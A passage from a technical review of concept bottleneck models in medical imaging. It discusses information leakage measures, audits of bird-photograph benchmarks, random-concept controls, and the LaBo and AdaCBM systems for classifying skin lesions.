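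Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the predictor with true scores, and the ranges in the table support this. However, the sequential model had a slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. Some of that difference may be leakage, but some may be legitimate, because radiologists score in whole steps and a model's score can show that a spur is large for its category.

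They also examined which pixels affect each concept score, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up a score's sensitivity to each pixel as the image gradually replaces a neutral or random one. Their published maps are of birds. The pixels that mattered for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This was true of both the independent and joint models, so training the two parts separately had reduced leakage without making the scores depend on the right part of the picture. Heat maps alone are weak evidence, and the team concede that existing methods for making them may not suit concept bottlenecks.

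In the same year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues predicted labels from concepts unrelated to those labels (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*). According to Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025), Mahinpei's team found that rounding each score to 0 or 1, which makes it a "hard" concept, reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. The model's mistakes can still carry information. For example, if it wrongly reports a spur mostly in badly narrowed joints, a false "present" is evidence of a severe grade.

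Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the hard concepts and tried to recover the accuracy lost by using them. According to Makonnen and colleagues, the method adds a side channel of unnamed hard units that can hold whatever information the concepts lack. It also predicts the concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, so correcting one can update the others. With the side channel, the named scores do not have to carry the extra information, but part of the diagnosis then has no explanation.

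### Measuring leakage

The measures that researchers proposed in 2025 come from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y before anyone looks at the image. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. For concept i, let cᵢ be the true value and ĉᵢ the model's score. Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage as

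CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

CTL is the information the concept score carries about the diagnosis, minus the information the true concept carries, divided by the entropy of the diagnosis, H(y). For example, a model might give a veil score of 0.30 to every benign lesion and 0.35 to every melanoma in a group where no lesion has a veil and half are melanomas. H(y) is then 1 bit. The true veil label is the same for every lesion, so it carries 0 bits about the diagnosis, while the score separates the two diagnoses exactly and carries 1 bit. CTL is therefore 1, the maximum.

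A companion measure, interconcept leakage, shows whether two scores share more information than the two real features do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

To check the measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the drop in a model's accuracy when true concept values replace all its scores. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this drop. Two models classified synthetic pictures of coloured shapes with 100 per cent accuracy and predicted every concept correctly. When true values replaced their scores, one model stayed at 100 per cent, while the other, trained with a smaller λ, fell to about 33 per cent.

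Across many models, the correlation between CTL and this loss was 0.54 to 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.72 on the bird photographs. It was weakest, at 0.49, on the skin images, which were the only medical data. On those images, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how badly corrections go, which is too little to certify an individual clinical model.

Makonnen and colleagues measure all the concepts at once and ask what the scores add for someone who already knows the true values:

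I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. Their estimate of the leakage is how much adding the scores reduces prediction error, measured as log loss. They validated this method only on synthetic data, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates generally followed the true level, but they depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information.

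The two measures miss different kinds of leakage. CTL subtracts one total from another, so if a veil score detects real veils poorly but makes up the lost information from purple ink, the totals match and CTL is zero. The conditional measure would detect the ink. But when the true concepts fully determine the label, H(y | c) is zero and the conditional measure must be zero too, even if the veil score alone is enough to determine the diagnosis. The knee data are fairly close to this case, since the radiologists' ten scores predict the grade with an error of only 0.16. Both measures also treat any detail finer than the concept labels as leakage. If the labels record only whether a veil is present, a score that rises with the size of the veil will appear to leak information.

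### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Much of the evidence that CBMs can be accurate comes from the bird photographs, on which Koh's team gave every bird of a species the same 112 attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares those labels with the dataset's original ones, for which one online worker labelled each photograph. The two sets agree on about 82 per cent of image-attribute pairs, so a model that reported only what each photograph shows would match about 82 per cent of the species labels. The joint CBM in the audit matched 95 per cent, which a model can do by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

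The team then trained classifiers on the per-photograph labels alone. The best identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, compared with 72.6 per cent for the joint CBM and 76.9 per cent for a concept embedding model. A CBM could exceed 37.5 per cent without hidden information, because the workers made mistakes and a photograph shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. Still, the labels do not account for about half of the CBM's accuracy.

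Very little information about the species bypassed the CBM's concept scores. A new linear classifier that received only those scores reached 69.0 per cent accuracy, and 68.5 per cent after the team rounded every score to 0 or 1. Rounding removed almost nothing because each species has its own fixed pattern of 112 labels, which identifies it even in binary form. Independently trained models with hard concepts are free of leakage only if the concept labels describe the individual image, although Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. For the embedding model, a classifier given the scores was 7 points less accurate than the model itself, and most of the missing information was in the hidden vectors.

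To find out where the information in the concept scores came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each feature could cover. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could then identify the species from those scores.

| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
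| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores held roughly as much information about the species as the per-photograph labels did. Joint training on the same patches raised species accuracy to 55 per cent and lowered concept accuracy to 71 per cent, as one would expect if the scores were coming to represent species more and attributes less. The team caution that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

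Small patches did not ensure that a score came from the right patch either. With species labels, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes mostly peaked on the bird's head, which is distinctive enough to identify the species. Training on per-photograph labels raised the share of body attributes located correctly from 18 to 46 per cent. In the embedding model, blurring the relevant body part lowered its concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, and a person reading the scores could not tell why.

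Medical datasets can have the same fault. For the knee patients with filled-in zeros, a model can score well on most concepts by estimating the overall state of the joint.

### Concepts added to a finished network

Labelling concepts in every image is expensive, so many developers use a post-hoc bottleneck. They freeze a trained network and add one layer that turns its activations into concept scores, followed by a label predictor. The new layer learns its concepts from a separate set of examples or from labels supplied by an image-text model such as CLIP.

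In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such models with meaningless random combinations of activations. As they added more random "concepts", accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real, named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

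Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts with scores a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. Half the sum of the scores is a₁ and half their difference is a₂, so the label predictor can recover the activations and use them as if there were no bottleneck. More generally, if the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are almost certain to be enough to recover them. A linear label predictor can do this when the concept scores are linear functions of the activations, as they are in many post-hoc models. A long concept list therefore does little to limit the information that reaches the label predictor, even when a clinician has approved every concept.

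To test whether real concept names fared better, the team used 36 classes of synthetic pictures showing shapes with known colours and textures. They compared the usual trained label predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. The fixed predictor cannot adapt to scores that mean something other than the named concepts.

| Source of concept training | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Fixed correct rule |
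|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Unrelated abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures was visible when the label predictor was trained. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, rarely detected the concepts in these artificial images. Its concept accuracy looks reasonable because most concepts are absent from any one image, but the fixed rule did barely better than guessing (3 per cent).

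Random mistakes in a quarter of the labels did little harm because they averaged out. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that label errors leave the learned concept unchanged if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations. For error δₖ in the label of concept k and activation fⱼ, the condition is that the average of δₖ × fⱼ is zero for every k and j. A dermatologist's occasional slips may come close to meeting this condition. If an image-text model labels a veil as present whenever a lesion looks malignant, its errors are correlated with the activations, and using it to label more images would repeat them.

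The team use "faithfulness" to mean that the concept scores match the true concepts, which is closer to grounding than to the faithfulness of a whole explanation. They distinguish unfaithful scores from leakage and show that a model can have either problem alone. The layer trained on task images with true labels made no concept errors, yet its trained label predictor had a score of 0.56 on a standard leakage measure, where 0 means no leakage. The layer trained on abstract patterns got the concepts badly wrong but had a leakage score of 0 under the fixed rule. This second case is weaker evidence, because the fixed rule makes the leakage score 0 by definition. The label predictor did not use hidden information, but the concept scores may still have contained some.

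A hospital could run one check without labelling any concepts. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the images used for learning concepts from the images in the task. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the more concept accuracy fell on the task, with a correlation above 0.9 for synthetic pictures and above 0.85 for bird photographs. If a classifier can easily tell a hospital's scans from the textbook images used to train a model on its concepts, the hospital should check the concept scores before relying on them.

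### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, because labeling everything is too expensive and nobody can foresee every feature that will matter. A model that uses only the listed concepts is therefore less accurate, and people tend not to accept lower accuracy in return for a better explanation. Such a model also can't fully explain the label.

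The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the extra part of the representation, R, must supply the information about the label Y that the concepts C lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the image. Second, the information about each concept must be in a part of the representation that a correction overwrites, so that the correction has its intended effect. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss that measures the label error when true values replace all the concept scores. This trains the label predictor to work well with corrected concepts.

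The main test kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A CBM with 500 additional unnamed units, trained with the new term, identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independent CBM. It predicted the concepts almost as well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939) and improved more when given corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species, about as many as two independent CBMs share when they start from different random values. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why, on this evidence, anyone should call only one of the models interpretable.

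These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they don't settle whether the explanation is faithful. Parisini and colleagues found that poor results after corrections prove a CBM leaks, but good results don't rule leakage out. They also found that embedding models with severe leakage can respond well to corrections. Comparing only the five largest weights also leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The leaky model classifies about 26 more birds correctly in every hundred, and its named concepts don't explain the improvement.

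Letting concept scores carry unnamed information may be acceptable when classifying birds, but in a clinic that information could be the ink around a mole or the make of a scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general problem of deep networks and does not try to address them. The appeal of a CBM, though, is that a doctor can catch this kind of error by reading the scores.

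The defence is more convincing when the extra information sits in separate units, because a linear label predictor can then show their total contribution on its own line, beside the veil and the pigment network. A dermatologist who sees that "unnamed features" supply most of the evidence knows how little the explanation covers. She can't tell how little it covers if the same information sits inside the veil score.

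### Repairs and what they cost

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes a measure of leakage, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* turns it into a training penalty. The system, f-CBM, compares the information about the label in each predicted concept score, I(ĉᵢ; y), with that in the true concept, I(cᵢ; y). It adds the squared difference, scaled by the entropy of the label, to the usual joint loss. It also replaces the linear label predictor with a separate learned curve for each pairing of concept and class. The curves are still easy to plot, and their flexibility makes training less likely to compensate for an overly simple label predictor by leaking extra information into the scores.

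On news articles with pictures, the penalty cut task leakage by 73 per cent and accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Classifying birds was harder. With 15 species and the smaller of two CLIP networks, f-CBM reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.2 per cent for an independent CBM and 91.3 per cent for the black box. With the larger network, f-CBM leaked more than the independent CBM (a CTL of 0.045 against 0.025).

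None of the tests used medical data, and the concept labels came from models such as CLIP, which compare images and text. The penalty pushes each concept score to carry as much information about the class as its training label does. If CLIP's labels already contain information about the class beyond the concept itself, the penalty will preserve it. Labels from clinicians would avoid that problem, but they would bring back the expense that automatic labelling was meant to save.

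In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with medical images. They intended their system, GenCBM, to let a doctor see what a concept score responds to.

1. The team train an image generator on skin photographs or chest X-rays, along with an encoder that converts a real image into the generator's internal code.
2. A concept predictor learns to score the concepts from that code.
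3. To check a concept, the system shifts the code step by step in the direction that raises or lowers its score, and generates a new image at each step.
4. It compares each new image with the unshifted version and marks the pixels that changed most. Pixels that stand out in at least five of the comparisons form the map for that concept.

The altered images are counterfactuals, which show how the lesion's image would have to change for the model to score the concept higher or lower. If raising the veil score added a purple ring around the mole, a dermatologist would immediately see that the score depended partly on ink.

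The method detected concepts about as well as the best rival systems. Its average F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms, was 63 per cent for seven skin concepts and 39 per cent for 14 chest findings. The chest score is low for any system whose explanations depend on those findings. Fang and colleagues report neither diagnostic accuracy nor a leakage measure, and they support their claim of better localisation with example images rather than a score. The method also needs a good image generator for each type of scan, and a check can reveal only features that the generator can draw.

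### What a medical study would have to report

To show that its concept explanations are faithful, a study would need most of the following results on patients who were not in the model's training data.

- **Accuracy from the experts' own concept labels.** Parisini and colleagues recommend starting here, with a linear label predictor and then more flexible ones. A CBM that is more accurate than all of them is probably using something beyond the labelled concepts. The knee CBM passes this test and the bird CBM fails it.
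- **How the experts made those labels.** They should label each image separately and without knowing the diagnosis. Otherwise the labels themselves may contain it, and agreement with them proves little.
- **Accuracy with altered scores.** The study should replace all the scores with expert labels, then round them to 0 or 1, and finally swap the concepts for the same number of random ones. A model that depends on its concepts should improve or hold steady with expert labels and do much worse with random concepts.
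- **Leakage for each concept, with its uncertainty.** An average can hide one badly contaminated score, and that may be the one a doctor decides to correct.
- **The effect of erasing a sign.** Blurring the veil should lower the veil score, and blurring an equally large area elsewhere should not. This requires an expert to mark where the sign is, at least in a sample of images. It is also the only test on this list that would directly expose a veil score driven by ink.
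- **The share of the diagnosis that comes from unnamed units**, if the model has any, shown for each patient as well as on average.

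## LaBo: skin lesion classification from features written by a language model

Many of these tests need images on which an expert has marked every concept, and for most diseases nobody has made such labels. LaBo (Language Guided Bottlenecks) doesn't need them. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write the concepts and used CLIP to score them, so the only human labels in the system are the class names. They tested LaBo on 11 image collections. Ten show things like birds, aircraft and food, and the other is HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic photographs of seven kinds of pigmented lesion, including melanoma and ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi). Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, assembled the photographs from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland.

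### From a disease name to fifty phrases

LaBo builds its list of concepts as follows.

1. GPT-3 receives five prompts about each class, asking what it looks like and about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. It writes 500 sentences per class, which took about five minutes and cost about 20 cents.
2. A smaller language model, T5, splits the sentences into short phrases. "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". The team trained T5 on 500 examples from five of the datasets, none of them medical.
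3. A program deletes the class name or replaces it with a general word such as "lesion". Otherwise CLIP could match a picture directly to the word "melanoma", and the phrase would explain nothing.
4. A formula selects 50 phrases per class, which makes 350 for the seven skin lesions.

The program in step 3 searches only for the name itself. One of the top phrases for the tiger lily in the flower dataset still includes the plant's Latin name.

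The selection formula rewards phrases that separate the classes and sets of phrases that do not repeat each other. Let S_y be all the candidate phrases for class y, and C_y the subset that LaBo keeps. The quality of the subset is

F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂).

The first sum adds up the discriminability D(c) of each phrase c in C_y. The second measures coverage by adding up the similarity φ between each candidate c₁ in S_y and the closest kept phrase c₂. φ is the cosine similarity of the two phrases' CLIP vectors. Once the subset contains "dark brown or black", adding "brown or black" hardly raises the coverage. LaBo repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F most. F is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less to a larger subset, so this greedy method finds a subset whose F is within a constant factor of the best possible.

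To compute D(c), LaBo averages the similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over all classes. This gives each class a share p(y|c), and the shares sum to 1. Discriminability is the negative entropy of those shares:

D(c) = Σ p(y|c) ln p(y|c), summed over the classes.

The table works this out for three invented phrases and three classes.

| Phrase | Average similarity to each class | Shares | D(c) |
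|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.24, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.639 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.099 |
| Slightly peaked | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125 | −1.095 |

For the peaked phrase, the sum is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.639. This is larger than the sum for the uniform phrase, so LaBo ranks the peaked phrase higher. The last row is probably closer to the case of skin lesions, since every image shows a small pigmented patch and CLIP's averages are unlikely to differ much. In that row, the phrase scores only 0.004 higher than the uniform one. On HAM10000, Yang's team set α to 10 million and β to between 0.1 and 15, which suggests that the differences in D were tiny.

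The formula for D(c) also does not include the class that the phrase describes. If GPT-3 writes a phrase about melanoma and CLIP matches it only to vascular lesions, the phrase gets a high score and can enter the list for melanoma. With one labelled image per class, the average for each disease comes from a single image.

### Weights that can only be positive

CLIP turns the image into a vector x and each phrase into a vector t_c. The concept score is their dot product, s_c = x · t_c, so the concept predictor needs no training. The label predictor gives class y the total

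Σ w_{y,c} s_c, with w_{y,c} = exp(W_{y,c}) / Σ exp(W_{y,c′}),

and picks the class with the highest total. The numbers W are the only ones that LaBo trains. The fraction is a softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each class sum to 1. (Yang and colleagues describe the softmax as running across the concepts, although their printed formula sums over the classes. The weights are positive in both versions.)

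Before training, LaBo gives each phrase a higher weight in W for the class GPT-3 wrote it for, so a phrase written for melanoma counts towards melanoma from the start. This initialisation helped most when images were scarce. Removing the softmax lowered average accuracy over the 11 datasets from 63.0 to 52.7 per cent with one image per class, and from 85.7 to 81.3 per cent with all the training images.

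LaBo's weights are positive, so a concept cannot count directly against a disease, although doctors often rule a disease out because a sign is present. Suppose "thin white halo" has a weight of 0.05 for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin nodule, and 0.01 for melanoma. If the halo's score rises by 0.10, the total for dermatofibroma rises by 0.005 and the total for melanoma by 0.001. Melanoma becomes less likely relative to dermatofibroma, but a dermatologist who reads the explanation for melanoma will see the halo listed as slight evidence for it.

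Corrections are also awkward, for the same reason as in Koh's bird models. No fixed cosine similarity corresponds to "absent", so a dermatologist who sees no halo has no obvious number to enter.

### Eleven datasets and one medical one

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on the same CLIP network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
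|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo, mean of 11 datasets | 63.35 | 68.10 | 72.08 | 76.19 | 79.11 | 85.72 |
| Linear probe, mean of 11 datasets | 51.69 | 65.13 | 72.33 | 77.38 | 81.53 | 87.38 |
| LaBo, HAM10000 | 36.62 | 45.17 | 45.87 | 52.04 | 55.72 | 81.39 |
| Linear probe, HAM10000 | 33.13 | 55.32 | 44.48 | 48.26 | 61.69 | 83.18 |

Across the 11 datasets, LaBo leads the probe by almost 12 points with one image per class, but the probe leads from four images per class onward. LaBo's one-image lead comes largely from datasets of familiar animals and objects. On CIFAR-10, whose classes include horses, frogs and aeroplanes, LaBo reached 91 per cent with one image per class and the probe reached 62 per cent. GPT-3 can describe a frog, for example, and CLIP was trained on many captioned pictures of frogs.

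On HAM10000, LaBo is more accurate than the probe at one, four and eight images per class, and less accurate at two, at sixteen and on the full data. Averaged over these six training set sizes, it trails the probe by 1.5 points, whereas it leads by 1.5 points across all 11 datasets. The probe's accuracy fell 11 points when its training set grew from 14 images to 28, which makes sense only if accuracy depended heavily on which images were drawn. Yang and colleagues give no error ranges, so a gap of three or four points in either direction is weak evidence that one method is better.

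A program that always answered "mole" would be right about 67 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for the best few-shot model. Moles make up 6,705 of the 10,015 images, and the team split the images class by class, so the test set has the same share of moles. The program would also miss every melanoma. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that overall accuracy can mislead on HAM10000 for this reason and recommends measures such as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Always answering "mole" gives a balanced accuracy of one in seven, or 14 per cent. A few-shot model trained on equal numbers of each lesion can't learn that moles are common, and it may have scored much higher than 14 per cent on this measure, but the published accuracies aren't enough to tell.

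With all the training images, both methods beat the simple rule. LaBo classified 818 of the 1,005 test images correctly, and the probe 836. Three aspects of the set-up affect how far to trust these numbers.

- The probe used CLIP's image features from before their projection into the space shared with text, while LaBo must work inside that space. Some of the gap may come from the projection rather than from the phrases.
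- Both methods used 1,000 further labelled images to choose their settings. A hospital with only seven labelled images could not have done this, so the one-shot results are somewhat flattering.
- HAM10000 often contains several photographs of one lesion, and the team describe splitting by image. The same mole may therefore appear in both training and test sets, which would raise the full-data accuracy of both methods.

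The collection also lets a classifier score well by recognising where an image came from. One of its four image series, from a digital mole-monitoring system in Vienna, has 3,954 images, of which 3,720 are moles and 24 are melanomas. This series supplies more than half of the moles in the whole dataset. A classifier that recognises the look of these images can label them all as moles and be right 94% of the time. A concept score that picks up the same look will seem informative whatever its phrase means. Test images from the same two sites cannot reveal this problem, so the later KnoBo paper tested LaBo on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

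### What crowdworkers saw in the phrases

The phrases that LaBo weighted most heavily for skin lesions include these:

| Lesion | Top three phrases |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | "dark brown or black in color"; "large and dark"; "flesh-colored, brown, or black" |
| Melanocytic nevus (mole) | "color is tan"; "dark brown or black color"; "small, round, and slightly raised" |
| Dermatofibroma | "generally not painful"; "red, brown, or purple in color"; "thin white halo around them" |

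LaBo uses nearly the same phrase about dark colour for melanoma and for moles, the two lesions that doctors most need to tell apart. None of its melanoma phrases names a sign from the seven-point checklist. The language model was asked what each lesion looks like, but not how it looks through a dermatoscope, and its answers read like advice to patients. For dermatofibroma, Tschandl and colleagues describe the most common dermoscopic pattern as a white patch in the centre with fine lines around the edge, whereas LaBo's phrase describes white at the edge.

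The phrase "generally not painful" is true of many dermatofibromas, but a photograph cannot show whether a lesion hurts. CLIP still computes a similarity score between the image and the phrase, and LaBo gives this phrase more weight than any other for the disease. It is not known which features of the image affect the score.

To judge the phrases systematically, Yang's team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each phrase, three workers looked at 12 images and selected those that the phrase described. Two of the 12 were controls from other classes. The other ten depended on the measure:

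- For factuality, they were images of the class that the phrase was meant to describe.
- For groundability, they were the ten images to which CLIP gave the highest score for the phrase.

Each measure is the share of the ten images that workers selected. On HAM10000, factuality was 15.05 per cent and groundability 18.83 per cent. On average, workers judged that a phrase fitted about 1.5 of ten images of its own disease and 1.9 of the ten images that CLIP matched to it best. The averages over all 11 datasets were 24.0 per cent for factuality and 14.1 per cent for groundability, so HAM10000 was below average on the first and a little above average on the second.

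These numbers are low for a system whose explanations consist of the phrases, but the method probably understates the phrases' quality on skin. The workers were not dermatologists. The team also discarded answers that selected a control image, unless all three workers had selected one. This is a sensible check on attention for birds, but for skin lesions it discards the answer of a worker who correctly ticks a dark control mole for "dark brown or black", and it favours workers who tick few images. The evaluation covered only 35 phrases, the top five for each of seven classes.

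The same ratings show no sign that setting the initial weights from GPT-3's matching of phrases to lesions made the explanations of skin lesions more factual. When training started from random weights instead, factuality on HAM10000 rose to 19.71 per cent and groundability to 20.00 per cent, though with 35 phrases the difference may be due to chance. Across all the datasets, random initial weights lowered factuality from 24.0 to 14.1 per cent.

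### Do the words matter?

LaBo's 81 per cent on HAM10000 might seem to show that its phrases capture something about skin disease. That does not follow, because LaBo is open to the problem that Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random concepts. A class total is

Σ w_{y,c} (x · t_c) = x · (Σ w_{y,c} t_c).

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the image vector x. If the weights are unconstrained and there are enough phrases, it can reproduce any linear probe exactly, even if the phrases are meaningless.

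Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer concepts. For k random concept vectors and an image vector of d numbers, they prove that the expected squared error in copying a probe with weights v is at most

λ (1 − k/d) ‖v‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d,

where λ is the variance of the image vectors in their most variable direction. The version of CLIP that LaBo uses gives d = 768. On ImageNet, with 50,000 phrases, the error is zero. On HAM10000, with 350 phrases, the factor 1 − k/d is 0.54, so the theorem does not guarantee a perfect copy. It is only an upper bound, though, and if dermoscopic images vary in fewer directions than 768, random vectors would do better than it suggests.

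LaBo's positive weights give less protection than they appear to, because only the difference between two classes' weights decides which class scores higher, and that difference can be negative. With enough phrases, positive weights can still reproduce any probe's predictions, although the class totals may then be so close together that training fails to find the right weights.

Experiments with random words support the theory. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score bird photographs against phrases from GPT-3 and against random phrases of one to five English words, then trained a linear classifier on each set of scores. With 512 phrases, equal to the number of dimensions in that CLIP network's image vector, the classifier using random phrases was as accurate as the one using GPT-3's. With 64, it was much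 less accurate. They also found 32 phrases that let a classifier identify 200 bird species with 60.3 per cent accuracy, about the same as LaBo with 200 phrases (60.9 per cent).

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) sorted everyday photographs into 100 classes with over 85 per cent accuracy using random strings of letters as concepts, and did so again using terms from Roman law. These bottlenecks were also linear from image features to answer. The team propose putting a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. They also want comparisons with irrelevant concepts to become standard practice.

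*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023), often cited alongside these results, studied classification without any training images. An earlier method had improved CLIP by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Roth's team replaced the descriptions with random words and characters. Over eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.34 per cent with the class name alone, 58.56 with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 with the random text. The gain came mainly from averaging over many versions of the prompt. Every prompt still contained the class name, which accounted for most of the accuracy. LaBo removes the names, so without training images, random words would give it only chance accuracy. Roth's result shows that a gain in accuracy from adding descriptions may not be due to their content, but it is little evidence about a trained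 bottleneck.

Yang's team ran a control of their own, in which they chose phrases at random instead of by the formula.

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection formula | 63.03 | 67.79 | 71.88 | 76.08 | 79.10 | 85.71 |
| Random selection | 59.24 | 64.71 | 70.42 | 74.07 | 78.29 | 85.06 |

The random phrases still came from what GPT-3 had written about the right class, so the comparison tests the formula, not whether LaBo needs meaningful phrases. The formula adds almost four points with one image per class and less than one point with all the images.

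Swapping the language model gives better evidence that the content of the phrases sometimes matters. On ImageNet with one image per class, accuracy was 51.1 per cent with phrases from the largest GPT-3 and 43.1 per cent with phrases from the smallest. With all the images, it was 84.0 per cent with either. Content matters only when there are too few images to supply the knowledge in the phrases. If GPT-3's phrases added useful knowledge about skin lesions, LaBo should do better in the few-shot tests on HAM10000, but it has no consistent lead there. Retraining the skin model with 350 random phrases would be an easy further test.

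### Adapting CLIP to medical images

Few of the captions that CLIP learned from describe dermoscopic photographs. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues argue in *AdaCBM* (2024) that LaBo doesn't make up for this because it trains only the weights after the bottleneck. Their system puts a small trainable network, an adapter, between CLIP's image encoder and the concept scores. The score for a phrase becomes F(x) · t_c, where F is the adapter.

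They also changed how phrases are chosen. GPT-4 describes each disease's colour, shape, size and texture in phrases of set lengths. A t-statistic then ranks each phrase by how much higher it scores on images of its own disease than on the rest. This ranking avoids the oddity in LaBo's D(c). A fixed mask lets each phrase count only for the disease it was chosen for, whereas LaBo can give weight to a phrase about moles when scoring melanoma.

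The team tested the models on HAM10000, microscope images of four types of blood cell, and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 80.9 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| LaBo, 10 phrases per class | 73.0 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| LaBo, 50 phrases per class | 74.9 | 57.6 | 75.8 |
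| LaBo, 50 phrases, 10,000 training rounds | 80.3 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| AdaCBM, 10 phrases per class | 82.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 |

LaBo needed very long training to approach the 81.4 per cent that its developers had reported. AdaCBM matched or slightly beat the linear classifier with a fifth of the phrases. But AdaCBM's adapter includes a non-linear step that the linear classifier lacks, and the comparison has no black-box model with the same adapter, so the extra two points on skin lesions may come from that step rather than from the concepts.

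The study also directly tests the effect of having a clinician write the concepts, which few studies do. A senior doctor supplied ten phrases each for colour, shape, size and texture, and the team ran both systems with the doctor's phrases and with GPT-4's.

| | Doctor's phrases | GPT-4's phrases |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo, skin | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| AdaCBM, skin | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| LaBo, blood cells | 54.7 | 59.6 |
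| AdaCBM, blood cells | 74.3 | 74.1 |

For skin lesions, accuracy was about the same whether GPT-4 or the doctor wrote the phrases. GPT-4 may describe the visible signs as well as the doctor does, and many of the phrases were close in meaning. Both lists, for instance, describe dermatofibromas as dome-shaped. Alternatively, the wording may hardly affect accuracy, in which case random phrases would have done as well. The team did not test random phrases, so the result fits both explanations.

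The adapter makes the second explanation more likely. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as moving an image's vector towards a phrase when the image contains that concept. But it is trained only on diagnoses, without labels for the concepts in each image, which corresponds to setting λ to zero in Koh's joint training. The training can break whatever loose link CLIP had made between "dome-shaped" and domed lesions if that improves the diagnosis, and the team report no check on whether the scores still match their names. One of the six phrases in their example explanations of a correctly diagnosed melanoma is "no regression areas shown". In the seven-point checklist, signs of regression count towards melanoma, so their absence should count against it.

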